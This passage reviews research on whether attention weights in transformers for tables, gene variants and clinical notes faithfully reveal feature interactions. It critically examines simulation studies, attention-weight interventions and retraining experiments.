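Suppose a table has 24 yes/no features, all equally common and unrelated, and the outcome is a·b + c·d. A method that ranks a, b, c and d above the other 20 has found the relevant features but not the interactions. The ranking would be the same if the outcome were a·c + b·d, a·d + b·c, or a + b + c + d, which has no interactions.

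A ranking of single features is enough to identify an interaction only if the outcome depends on that interaction and nothing else, because the relevant features are then the interacting ones. Many simulations in genetics are designed this way, but in a patient table most useful features also have effects of their own.

### A test with ten columns

Dubbeldam and colleagues tested the weights between features directly. Each simulated table had ten columns, and they picked one column at random as the outcome, which left nine input features. They knew which of the 45 pairs of columns had a true link.

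They generated two kinds of table, with three datasets of each:

- **Gaussian tables.** Each pair of columns had a 26.7% chance of a link, which gives about 12 links per table. The values came from a multivariate normal distribution in which two columns without a link are independent once the other eight are known.
- **Nonlinear tables.** Three hidden random numbers fed into a network of causes and effects. A formula such as (x₁x₂ + x₁²)/2 computed each column from its causes, and the researchers added noise. They linked each cause to its effect, any two causes of the same effect, and columns that shared a hidden cause.

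The researchers trained an FT-Transformer and three graph-based networks (FiGNN, INCE and T2G-Former) designed to learn how strongly each pair of columns is linked. The training sets had 1,000 to 4,000 rows. For each model and table, they tried 50 settings and then trained the best one ten times on each split of the data.

To get one map from the FT-Transformer, they averaged the attention weights over all test rows, heads and layers, with the output token standing for the outcome column. They then set each token's weight on itself to zero and divided each row by its largest remaining weight. For example, if a token had weights of 0.5 on itself and 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 on three others, the scores for those three would be 1, 0.5 and 0.17. This lets a feature have several strong links, but it also gives every feature at least one score of 1, even features with no true links.

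The final measure was ROC AUC, here the probability that a random linked pair has a higher score than a random unlinked pair. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. With 4,000 training rows, the results were:

| Table | FT-Transformer | FiGNN | INCE | T2G-Former | BDgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
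| Gaussian 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Nonlinear 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Nonlinear 3 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

BDgraph is a statistical method designed to find such links. It assumes normally distributed data, so it suits the Gaussian tables, but it also outperformed the networks on two of the three nonlinear tables. The tables therefore contained enough information to find many of the links.

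Dubbeldam and colleagues conclude that the networks' maps are close to random and that nobody should use them to explain feature interactions. Training on more data, up to 100,000 rows, did not help, although they tried this on only two of the six tables and without tuning the settings.

The FT-Transformer's average over the six tables is 0.51, but its scores range from 0.37 to 0.71. With so few pairs, a map unrelated to the true links can easily score 0.1 above or below 0.5 by chance, so the 0.37 is unremarkable. The 0.71 is harder to explain by chance, especially as the score on that table was between 0.71 and 0.75 for every training set size, but the highest of six scores is more likely to be this high by chance than a single score would be.

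### What the true links represent

These links record conditional dependence, which does not require an interaction. For example, suppose we toss two coins and the outcome is the number of heads. The coins are independent, but if we know there was exactly one head, we can infer the second coin's result from the first. The two inputs are therefore dependent given the outcome, so the true graph links them. But their effects on the outcome add, so the mixed difference is zero.

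The Gaussian tables contain no interactions at all. If every column has a mean of zero, the best prediction of the outcome y from the nine inputs is

−(K_y1·x₁ + K_y2·x₂ + … + K_y9·x₉) / K_yy,

where K is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and an entry of K is zero exactly when the two columns have no link. This is a weighted sum, so every mixed difference is zero. A correct map of the interactions in these tables would be empty, and BDgraph's nearly perfect scores are for finding something else.

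The formula also explains why a network might not learn the links between inputs. It does not contain K₁₂, the entry for the link between the first two inputs, so changing that link would not change the best way to predict the outcome. Training only rewards good predictions of the outcome, so it does not push the network to represent the 36 possible links between inputs.

Dubbeldam and colleagues justify their test with a chain of three columns, x₀ – x₁ – x₂, in which x₂ is the outcome. A good network should rely on x₁, because x₀ adds nothing once x₁ is known. This argument is sound for links between inputs and the outcome, but not for links between two inputs.

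Most of the score depends on those other links, because only nine of the 90 weights between different tokens are in the output token's row. If that row ranked the features perfectly by importance and all other weights were random, the ROC AUC would be only about 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The nonlinear tables contain interactions, but the true links also connect features that don't interact. For example, one formula in the simulation sets the outcome to (x₁x₂ + x₃²)/3. Only x₁ and x₂ interact, but the graph links all three pairs of features because all three features cause the same outcome.

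For yes/no outcomes, a missing link between two features in a graph of conditional dependence can rule out an interaction between them on the log-odds scale. If the features are independent given the outcome and all other columns, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the outcome by a separate factor for each feature, so their effects on the log-odds add. However, a link between two features does not establish that they interact.

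The experiment is good evidence against using an averaged attention map to infer how a table's columns depend on each other. It does not show whether large weights mark non-additive effects. Testing that would require a score that counts only the pairs whose effects do not add. The artificial tables that Arık and Pfister used for TabNet, whose inputs are unrelated to each other but sometimes interact, would be a better starting point. Dubbeldam and colleagues decided against such tables because they wanted related inputs.

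### What averaging may have hidden

The result also applies only to averaged maps, which can hide a pattern that appears in only one head. Dubbeldam and colleagues acknowledge this and write that they found no strong evidence that another method would change the conclusion, but they report no comparison of methods.

Kolberg and colleagues averaged TabPFN's attention in the same way and note that its maps can vary substantially between samples, heads and layers, which gives some reason to expect differences.

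According to *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, the standard FT-Transformer code computes only the output token's row of the attention map in the last layer. Dubbeldam and colleagues, however, describe averaging complete maps from all layers. If these included a complete map for each head in the last layer, half of the averaged weights between features in a two-layer network had no influence on the output. A fairer test would leave out these weights and score each remaining head separately.

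### Does knowing the links improve predictions?

Dubbeldam and colleagues also trained the networks with all false links blocked, so that a token could receive information only from columns to which it had a true link. This usually improved predictions when there were few training rows. With 1,000 rows of the first nonlinear table, T2G-Former explained 70% of the variation instead of 61%, and the FT-Transformer explained 70% instead of 69%. With 4,000 rows, the FT-Transformer improved by almost nothing.

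They take this as a sign that networks predict better when they model feature interactions correctly. But blocking false links also reveals which inputs are directly linked to the outcome, and this alone could explain the improvement. On the second Gaussian table, INCE's share rose from 27% to 30% with 1,000 rows, even though that table has no interactions to model.

The results for FiGNN support the same conclusion. FiGNN has no token for the outcome, so blocking links gives it no information about which inputs to use, and it improved little or not at all on most tables. When the researchers removed the outcome token from T2G-Former, its improvement also shrank. The experiment therefore shows that prior knowledge of the links can help when data are scarce, but it does not show that the benefit comes from knowing which inputs interact.

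### Searching for interacting gene variants

Simulations are also common in genetics, where an interaction between gene variants is called epistasis. The variants are usually SNPs, positions at which a single letter of DNA differs between people. A study may cover 500,000 SNPs, which form about 125 billion pairs.

Graça, Nobre and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed transformer for high order epistasis detection in large-scale datasets*, tested a transformer on simulated studies with 1,000 SNPs, 800 patients and 800 healthy people. In each study, two to eight SNPs jointly determined the risk of disease through an additive, multiplicative, threshold or XOR rule. In its simplest form, XOR ("exclusive or") means the outcome occurs if exactly one of two features is present. If each feature is present half the time, neither predicts the outcome on its own.

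The network has one layer and one head, and only the token for the patient's disease status attends to the SNPs. It therefore produces one attention weight per SNP and none for pairs of SNPs.

Graça and colleagues changed an earlier version of this network in two ways. First, they divided the SNPs into six groups and computed attention separately for every two groups, so that each SNP had fewer irrelevant competitors. Second, they added a gradient to each SNP's total attention score, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to that SNP's token. (This is a relative of the gradient-weighted attention described earlier, but it adds the two quantities instead of multiplying them.)

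They counted an interaction as detected if all of its SNPs were among the 50 with the highest scores, the top 5%. The table shows the average detection rates:

| Rule | New method | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.6% | 58.0% (transformer, attention only) |
| Multiplicative | 74.8% | 43.7% (transformer, attention only) |
| Threshold | 63.5% | 39.1% (convolutional network) |
| XOR | 43.4% | 9.6% (feed-forward network) |

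These rates are far above chance. A random ranking would place both SNPs of a pair in the top 50 only 0.25% of the time, and would almost never place all eight SNPs of an eighth-order interaction there. But the new method missed more than half of the XOR interactions, and it often failed when the SNPs explained only 1% of the variation in disease.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the gradients, because the comparison also changes the grouping of SNPs. Graça and colleagues also chose the number of groups using simulated studies with the highest-order interactions, which may make the new method look somewhat better than it would on fresh data.

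"Detection" here means finding relevant features. The 50 SNPs with the highest attention scores form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and about 537 million sets of eight, and the scores don't show which of these sets interact. A separate search has to test the combinations against the patients' data. The scores make this search feasible by narrowing the candidates from 1,000 SNPs, which form about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ sets of eight, but the evidence for an interaction comes from the search.

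The difference is clearest under the additive rule. Detection was highest there, probably because each SNP has its own effect. But if the effects add on some scale, as the name suggests, there is no interaction to detect on that scale.

Graça and colleagues then applied the method to real data on coronary artery disease, rheumatoid arthritis and inflammatory bowel disease, with about 3,450 people for each. They kept the top 1,000 SNPs from each chromosome and searched them for genes that earlier studies had linked to the disease. For inflammatory bowel disease, the top SNPs included some in NOD2 and TLR4, two genes with a reported interaction. The researchers present this as a sign that the method detects epistasis.

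However, they analysed each chromosome separately, and NOD2 is on chromosome 16 while TLR4 is on chromosome 9. The network therefore never received both genes together and could not have learned an interaction between them. Their examples for the other two diseases also involve genes on different chromosomes. At most, these results show that the method can find genes that matter individually.

### When no variant has an effect of its own

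The simulations in *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* remove this ambiguity. They use 12 SNPs, two, three or four of which jointly determine the disease, and no single SNP predicts it. A 10% error rate in the disease labels limits accuracy to about 90%. An additive model stayed at 52%, while a feed-forward network reached 89% or 90% for all three interaction orders. The network must have learned the interaction, because nothing else in the data could raise its accuracy.

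The researchers then ranked the SNPs by how strongly the feed-forward network's output responded to each one. In every run, the top three or four were exactly the interacting SNPs. This ranking also covers only single features, but it identifies the interaction here because the data contain only one interaction and no other effects.

Small attention networks failed to learn such interactions among four or more features, so their weights could not have revealed them. Even with three features and no label errors, one attention layer was right only 71% of the time on average, and its accuracy varied widely between training runs.

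This is an extreme case. When the outcome followed a random rule that also gave single features and smaller groups some predictive value, the same kind of network was almost always right for up to four features. Clinical interactions are probably more like the random rule. A high lactate, for example, is a bad sign whether or not the patient is on a ventilator. This makes clinical interactions easier to learn but harder to identify from a ranking, because a feature can rank highly for its own effect.

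### Irrelevant columns in TabPFN

In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested whether attention in TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, separates useful columns from noise. They used a version with one feature per token and tables with 1,500 training rows and two informative features, then added random columns until there were 512 features.

The model's accuracy stayed high, and the two informative features always received the most attention in the last layer. In the widest tables, they received on average between 126 and 168 times as much attention as the random features, across three repeats with differently generated data. This is good evidence that attention can identify relevant features, at least in this model and when the other columns are pure noise.

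Correlated columns made the ranking less reliable. Hu and Ghelichi replaced up to 128 of the random columns with transformed copies of the informative features, such as their squares or product. Accuracy did not fall, but some copies drew attention away from the originals, and occasionally one of the two informative features dropped out of the top two. In one repeat, the originals' advantage over the other columns fell from 81-fold with two copies to 6-fold with 128. Patient tables also contain many near-copies, such as systolic and mean blood pressure.

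Hu and Ghelichi's experiment cannot show whether attention reveals interactions, because they did not build any into the data. They drew the two informative features for each class from a bell-shaped cluster. If the two clusters have the same shape, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the two features, with no interaction. Hu and Ghelichi suggest that the middle layers spread attention across features "to discover feature interactions", but they do not test this.

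Their heatmaps also show that attention can suggest a strong link between two features that are each important but do not interact. Nearly every token attends strongly to both features, which produces two bright columns. The square where the first feature's row crosses the second feature's column is therefore bright, but so are the squares above and below it.

### Four-way interactions in yeast

In *Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models*, Rijal, Holmes and colleagues (2025) used a much larger dataset, the real genotypes of about 100,000 yeast offspring from a single cross. They simulated a trait from 100 or 300 positions in the genome. Part of the trait was a sum of single effects, and the rest was a sum of products of four positions each. They could vary the balance between the two parts from fully additive to fully epistatic.

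With 100 positions, their attention network predicted the trait in new offspring better than a linear model or one with pairwise terms, especially when epistasis was strong. With 300 positions, it did about as well as the linear model, probably because learning so many interactions requires more data.

Rijal and colleagues also checked whether the network had learned how the effect of a position depends on the rest of the genome. They switched one position at a time in each test genotype and compared the predicted change in the trait with the true change. The network's predictions followed the true changes well, while the pairwise model consistently underestimated them. This test comes much closer to measuring interactions than a feature ranking does, because if two genotypes differ at only one other position, the difference between the changes caused by switching the same position in each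 is a mixed difference.

They knew all the sets of four positions but did not test whether the network or its attention map could identify them. They did look at attention maps from a version they trained on real growth rates in 18 environments, and found these maps "hard to interpret".

This is notable because their network should be an easy case. It has three attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and it predicts from a weighted sum. Like the first counterexample above, it would be additive if its attention weights were constant, so all its interactions must come from changes in those weights.

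An appendix to *Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models* gives a formula that helps to explain why an averaged map can miss these changes. In a simplified version of the network, each position has the value +1 or −1, depending on which parent it came from. The weight of position i on position j is then proportional to e^(xᵢ·xⱼ·α), where α is a learned number for that pair. Suppose there are three positions, α is 1 for one pair, and the other two numbers in the same row are 0:

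| Origin of positions i and j | Weight on j | Weight on each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Same parent | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Different parents | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| **Average** | **0.37** | **0.32** |

If both cases are equally common, the averaged map looks almost even, although the weight on j is nearly four times as large in one case as in the other. An additive network with constant weights of 0.37, 0.32 and 0.32 would produce practically the same averaged row. In this kind of network, a weight's variation between individuals is therefore a more promising sign of an interaction than its average. The yeast simulations would be a good test of this because the interacting sets are known.

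## Changing the attention weights and retraining the model

If a network's prediction relies on a pattern of attention weights, changing the pattern should change the prediction. Researchers can test this on any trained network and any patient, without simulated data.

Researchers can overwrite the attention weights in a trained network and leave everything else unchanged, which tests that one network. They can also retrain the network, either from a different random start or with a constraint on its weights, to see whether the same data lead to the same attention pattern each time.

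### A changed prediction is not yet an interaction

In the additive network from the first counterexample, the lactate token has a weight of 0.9 on age and 0.1 on itself. If we set the weight on age to zero and rescale the row so that it adds up to 1 again, lactate's weight on itself becomes 1 and the log-odds become 2 × lactate.

| Raised lactate | Over 70 | Original output | Output without the link |
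|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Mixed difference** | | **0** | **0** |

Two of the four outputs change by 0.9, so the network relies on the link. But the network has no interaction with or without the link, which carries only the separate effect of age. The output stays the same for patients with both features, so a test on those patients alone would suggest that the link has no effect.

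Testing for an interaction requires changing the weights and measuring the mixed difference again. In the earlier softmax example, lactate's weight ranged from 0.22 to 0.40, depending on the patient's age and ventilator use. If we fix it at its average of 0.30, raised lactate has the same effect in every patient. The mixed differences of −0.11 and −0.06 become zero, although no prediction changes by more than about 0.10. Fixing the weights removes only the interactions that come from changes in attention, and leaves those that arise in the feed-forward layers.

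Most published interventions measure the change in the prediction or its accuracy, so they can show that a network uses its attention weights, but not that it uses them to combine features.

### The 2019 debate about text models

The best-known interventions come from a debate about language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. Most of these networks use an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes words in order, so each word's vector also contains information about neighbouring words. A single attention layer then gives each word one weight, and the network predicts from the weighted average of the vectors.

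In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights in two ways. First, they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01.

In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", and the adversarial weights highlighted "was". The network's output was 0.01 with either set of weights, and shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.006. Results were similar for many other texts, even when one word had most of the weight. Jain and Wallace conclude that a heatmap of such weights does not show why the network made its prediction.

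One exception was the task of deciding from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient had diabetes. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction fails if the network does not attend to them.

Mixing between words may explain part of the general result. Suppose three words contribute 0, 0 and 6 to the score. Without mixing, the weights can set the average anywhere from 0 to 6. If the LSTM spreads the information so that the three vectors contribute 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the average stays between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the weights are. Consistent with this, attention weights agreed better with gradient-based word importance when the network did not mix words before the attention layer. For the diabetes task, the rank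 correlation was about 0.75 without mixing and 0.41 with the LSTM.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set selected attention weights to zero, instead of rearranging them, and measured the effect on the classification. Removing larger weights tended to have larger effects, but ranking the weights by their gradients often predicted the effects better than ranking them by size. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance and is not a fail-safe guide to it.

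### The reply: train the adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that adversarial weights do not belong to any real model. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed these parameters and chose new weights separately for each text. This gave them a lot of freedom, because an average film review in their data has 179 words, and they could adjust the weight of each word while keeping only one output constant.

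They therefore trained complete adversarial networks, each with one set of parameters for all texts. Each network was trained to match the original network's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They also trained networks whose attention weights were all equal.

They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For two words, swapping weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.08, and swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.37. The table shows F1 scores for four tasks, with the most accurate adversary among those whose average divergence was above 0.4:

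| Task | Normal attention | Equal weights | Adversary | Adversary's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |

The adversarial models support part of the original criticism, because they are real networks with very different attention weights and almost the same accuracy. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed the divergence between attention weights to 0.646 on the diabetes task, the F1 score fell to 0.690. On film reviews, a divergence of 0.615 did not reduce performance.

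The networks with equal weights test whether a task needs attention. On two further tasks, sorting news articles and newsgroup posts, equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01. Changing the weights on such tasks reveals little about whether attention explains the predictions, or as Wiegreffe and Pinter put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Equal weights lowered the score most on the diabetes task, which fits the exception that Jain and Wallace found.

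Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the normal network eight times from different random starts to see how much attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights were surprisingly similar across runs when the network classified the sentiment of sentences, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that adversarial weights no longer looked unusual. A large difference between two attention maps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much ordinary retraining changes them.

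A final test used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network had an F1 score of 0.753 with the original network's weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with an adversary's weights. On the film review and sentence tasks, the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that normal training produces weights that contain information about which words matter.

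That conclusion is convincing, but it is more about which words are relevant in the data than about whether attention weights are faithful to a network. An adversary may use the vector for "was", which also contains information about "waste". Its weights would then correctly show where it gets its information, but they would be useless to a network that processes each word without its neighbours. The guiding test also used more extreme adversaries than those in the table, and the one for diabetes had lost accuracy.

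The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different weights can give the same predictions, and say this should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one true explanation. But they argue that a set of weights can still be *an* explanation. Neither side tested whether words interact.

### The same tests on clinical notes

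Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the interventions on doctors' and nurses' notes. They used notes from intensive care patients to predict readmission, death within a year and 25 types of illness. They also used notes from 7,174 patients to predict complications after hip or knee surgery. Shuffled and adversarial weights left the predictions unchanged in a clear majority of cases.

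This was also true of networks that did not mix words before the attention layer, so mixing cannot be the whole explanation. The notes averaged about 2,600 to 3,900 words per patient, depending on the task, and probably repeated the same facts many times. If many words carry the same information, it matters little which of them get the weight.

Jain and colleagues added an informative test. They trained a logistic regression on the same notes, which gave each word a fixed score, and used the sizes of these scores to set the attention weights. These weights come from a model that is additive on the log-odds scale and takes no account of a word's context. The table shows the AUC, with the fixed scores used either only for prediction or during training as well:

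| Task | Learned weights | Scores swapped in after training | Scores used during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Types of illness | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The networks therefore predicted about as well when attention could not adapt to a word's context. The differences were larger on a second measure that is more sensitive when few patients have the outcome. For death within a year, it fell from 0.47 to 0.42 even when the network trained with the fixed scores. Adapting attention to the patient may help somewhat, but most of the accuracy does not depend on it.

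An LSTM with no attention layer did much worse, with AUCs of 0.63 for readmission and 0.74 for death. These networks needed an attention layer to perform well, though not the particular weights it learned.

### What carries over to tables

These experiments concern a single row of attention weights, one for each word. The closest equivalent in an FT-Transformer is the output token's row, which relates the output to individual features. The text networks had no equivalent of the weights between features, so their results neither support nor refute the claim that attention between lactate and age indicates an interaction.

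Tables also leave less room for adversarial weights than long texts do. With 16 features and an output token, a head has 17 weights per row, compared with 179 or 3,900 for the texts. But a network with several heads and layers has many more rows to adjust, and the earlier results on non-identifiability show that weights can be ambiguous in wide tables.

After the first layer of an FT-Transformer, each feature's token also contains information from other features, much as an LSTM's output for a word contains information from the surrounding words. Overwriting an attention weight in a later layer may therefore have little effect, because the same information arrives through another token.

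Because tabular data has a fixed set of columns, one can also average a head's attention map over all patients, give every patient this average map, and measure accuracy and mixed differences again, which would make little sense for text. If neither result changes, the network does not use differences in attention between patients, and any interactions must arise elsewhere. The clinical notes experiment comes close to this test, because each word had the same score wherever it occurred, in all patients.

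### Removing the most attended variables

*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, October 2026) changes the attention weights between clinical variables, which makes its model more relevant to tables than the text models are. The model forecasts the next measurements of a patient in intensive care. For each variable, it stores the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent rate of change. To forecast lactate, for instance, it computes an attention-weighted average over all variables.

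On a dataset with 37 variables, Joshi and Hauskrecht set the weights of the three most attended variables to zero for each forecast and rescaled the others. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417, which is about 18 times the original error. Removing the three least attended variables lowered it by only about 0.00001. The error became 47 times as large for sodium forecasts but rose by only 19% for forecasts of troponin I, a marker of heart damage.

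Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. The experiment shows that this network relies on its attention weights, unlike many of the text networks. However, the comparison is easy to pass, because the three smallest of the 37 weights are probably close to zero and removing them would barely change the average in any network. Removing three variables at random, or several weaker variables with the same total weight, would be a more demanding comparison.

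The three most attended variables can include the one CVTA is forecasting. On another dataset, pH and haemoglobin attended strongly to themselves. Some of the increase in error may therefore come from removing a variable's own latest value, which has nothing to do with links between variables.

A more basic reason not to read CVTA's weights as interactions between measurements is that the weights do not depend on the measured values. The network computes them from the identity of each variable, the time since its last measurement, and whether the required measurements exist. In one patient with very high lactate, bicarbonate received the largest weight in the forecast, 0.22. The paper explains this by the body's acid balance, which is medically sensible, but the weight would have been the same if the patient's bicarbonate had been normal and the timing and availability of all measurements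 were unchanged.

With weights of this kind, the attention step adds up contributions from the measured values, so two values can interact only in later layers. The attention step does create interactions between a value and its age, because a recent bicarbonate result can count for more or less than an old one.

Joshi and Hauskrecht also trained a version without elapsed times, so its weights could vary only with the forecasting horizon and with which measurements existed. Its error on the same dataset was 6.6% higher. Removing variables had a large effect and removing elapsed times had a small one, which suggests that the network depends mainly on a fixed pattern of averaging. This does not hold for every dataset, since the error rose by 69% on one with much more frequent measurements.

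### Attention between patients

Two recent studies of tabular foundation models report large effects of attention between patients, not between features. Attention between patients lets a new patient's representation draw on similar earlier patients whose outcomes are known.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (May 2026) found that the second version of TabPFN behaves much like a weighted vote. At layer 9 of 12, attention becomes very concentrated, with an average maximum weight of 0.925. If the model assigns weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to four earlier patients when predicting for a new one, and the first two died, the vote gives a predicted risk of death of 0.8. Across 49 datasets, votes computed from the layer 9 weights had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities.

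Replacing the weights at layer 9 with equal weights reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, the same as always predicting the most common outcome. One would expect this from a vote, because equal weights give every new patient the same result.

This is strong evidence that the trained network depends on its attention pattern. It is not directly comparable with Wiegreffe and Pinter's results, because their networks had equal weights from the start of training and could adapt to them. Their experiment tests whether the task requires learned attention weights, whereas overwriting the weights of a finished network tests whether that network depends on them.

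The result also depends on the model's design. In TabICL's second version, removing any one of the twelve layers that compare patients lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, but setting equal attention weights in all twelve lowered it by 29 points. Intervening on only one layer could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that attention between patients hardly matters in this model.

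None of this identifies a feature interaction. If TabPFN gives a large weight to an earlier patient, the two patients may be similar in age, in lactate, or in some combination of the two, and the weight does not distinguish these cases.

In *The Standardization Trap* (October 2026), Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan measured interactions between the outcomes of training examples rather than between features. They tested whether changing one example's outcome alters the influence of another example's outcome on the prediction. They measured this with second derivatives, which are the equivalent of the mixed difference for very small changes. All five models they tested had such interactions.

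They then recalculated the derivatives, treating the attention scores as constants. This leaves out only the part of the interaction that arises because outcomes influence the attention scores, and it doesn't change any weights or predictions. The measured interaction fell by 85% on average, and by 75% to 95% in individual models.

Nguyen and colleagues note that this does not show the models need the interaction to predict well. But for locating an interaction, their method suits the question about features better than the other interventions here. One could calculate the second derivative of a network's log-odds with respect to age and lactate, once normally and once with the attention scores held constant. The difference would measure how much of that interaction comes from changes in attention. Even if the difference were large, the interaction might not appear in the age–lactate square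 of the map, because it could come from the output token's row, as in the softmax example.

### Which heads matter

Averaging an attention map over all heads treats the heads as about equally important. JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (August 2026) tested this assumption in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, using TransTab, a transformer for tables with six layers of eight heads. They trained it on 40 datasets of 500 to 96,320 rows. They scored each head by multiplying its output by the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that output, then removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 of the 48 heads.

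This gave 160 comparisons between different orders of removal. Removing the heads with the lowest scores first preserved accuracy best in 116 of them (72.5%), random removal was best in 33, and removing the most important heads first was best in 11. The scores are therefore informative but far from perfect.

Important heads appeared in every layer, and their positions differed between datasets, so there is no standard layer or head from which to read a map in a new clinical dataset. An average over all 48 heads may consist largely of weights that the network does not need. Researchers could score the heads first and draw maps only for the important ones, which might also improve the averaged maps that performed poorly on simulated data.

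Removing a head eliminates everything it contributes, including the value vectors, so it does not test the attention pattern on its own. A head that gives equal weight to every feature can be essential because it passes on all their values, even though its attention map shows no links between features.

### A thousand networks for the same patients

All the interventions so far start from a trained network. But neural networks begin with random parameters, and a different random start can lead to a different network with similar accuracy. To study this, Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained 1,000 versions of an LSTM with attention on clinical time series to predict death and to classify patients by severity of illness. The versions had the same architecture but different random starts.

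The attention scores for the same patient varied significantly between versions of the model, and high scores did not consistently fall on the same measurements at the same times. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable for explaining clinical decisions.

Some of this variation may be harmless. A patient's heart rate at ten o'clock is usually close to the rate at eleven, so two networks can attend to different hours and still use nearly the same information. Adding up the weights for each variable over time would show whether the networks at least give similar weight to the same variables. The weights in this study apply to single measurements, so the experiment does not directly test maps of links between features. There is little reason to expect those maps to be more stable, because a table has many more pairs than features and a feature can often be replaced by a correlated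 one.

Retraining does not always produce such variation, as the eight sentence-sentiment networks show. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks only to imitate the original's predictions, without any pressure to change the attention weights, and the resulting weights diverged from the original's by an average of between 0.04 and 0.10. The stability of the weights evidently depends on the data, so it has to be measured for each clinical model.

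The order of the heads in a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one network may do the same job as head 7 in another. Reordering the heads doesn't change the predictions if the rest of the layer changes accordingly. Comparing feature maps between networks therefore requires matching the heads first or averaging over them. Otherwise, equivalent networks can appear different.

### Could every map be faithful to its own network?

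A defender of attention maps can reply that the maps may change between training runs because the networks work differently. If one network combines lactate with age and another combines lactate with ventilation, accurate maps of the two should differ.

The reply is right that unstable weights alone do not prove that the maps are unfaithful, because two equally accurate networks can compute different functions. But it fails if the functions are the same. Two networks with the same output for every possible patient have the same mixed differences, so if their maps rank the pairs differently, at least one map is wrong about interactions.

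To establish this, researchers have to check whether the networks agree on artificially changed rows as well as on the patients in the table, because a mixed difference often requires combinations of features that few or no patients have.

Retrained networks offer a direct way to test the reply. For each network, one can record the attention weight between lactate and age and calculate their average mixed difference. The table gives invented results for three networks:

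| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight between lactate and age | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Mixed difference if the reply is right | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mixed difference if the reply is wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the mixed difference rises and falls with the weight, the maps reflect real differences between the networks. If it stays the same while the weight changes, the weight does not measure the interaction. The 1,000 networks of Yadav and Subbian would provide plenty of data to test this on time series.

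Even very accurate networks can have misleading attention. *Is Attention Interpretation?* tested networks on artificial collections of items in which the important items were known. Attention often reflected importance, but some networks had "silent failures", in which they classified the collections well even though their attention did not match the important items.

### Why unstable maps are weak evidence about disease

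If attention maps change when the network is retrained, this instability undermines conclusions about patients, even if each map is perfectly faithful to its own network. Suppose that being on a ventilator and receiving a high level of oxygen coincide in 98% of 521 patients, so only about ten have one without the other. One network may learn that lactate matters more in ventilated patients, and another that it matters more in patients on high oxygen. Both would predict almost equally well, and each map may correctly describe its own network.

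A researcher who trained only the first network would report an interaction with ventilation, but with a different random start would have reported one with oxygen. The patients and their disease are the same in both cases, so the random start determined the medical finding. The result therefore could not support a claim about the disease, though it could still support a claim about the first network, and a hospital that uses that network may need to know what it does.

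Unstable maps also make it easy to find a desired result. If a pair of features has a 10% chance of appearing among the strongest links of any one network, a team that trains 20 networks has an 88% chance of seeing the pair in at least one. If the team reported only that network's map, a chance result would look like a discovery.

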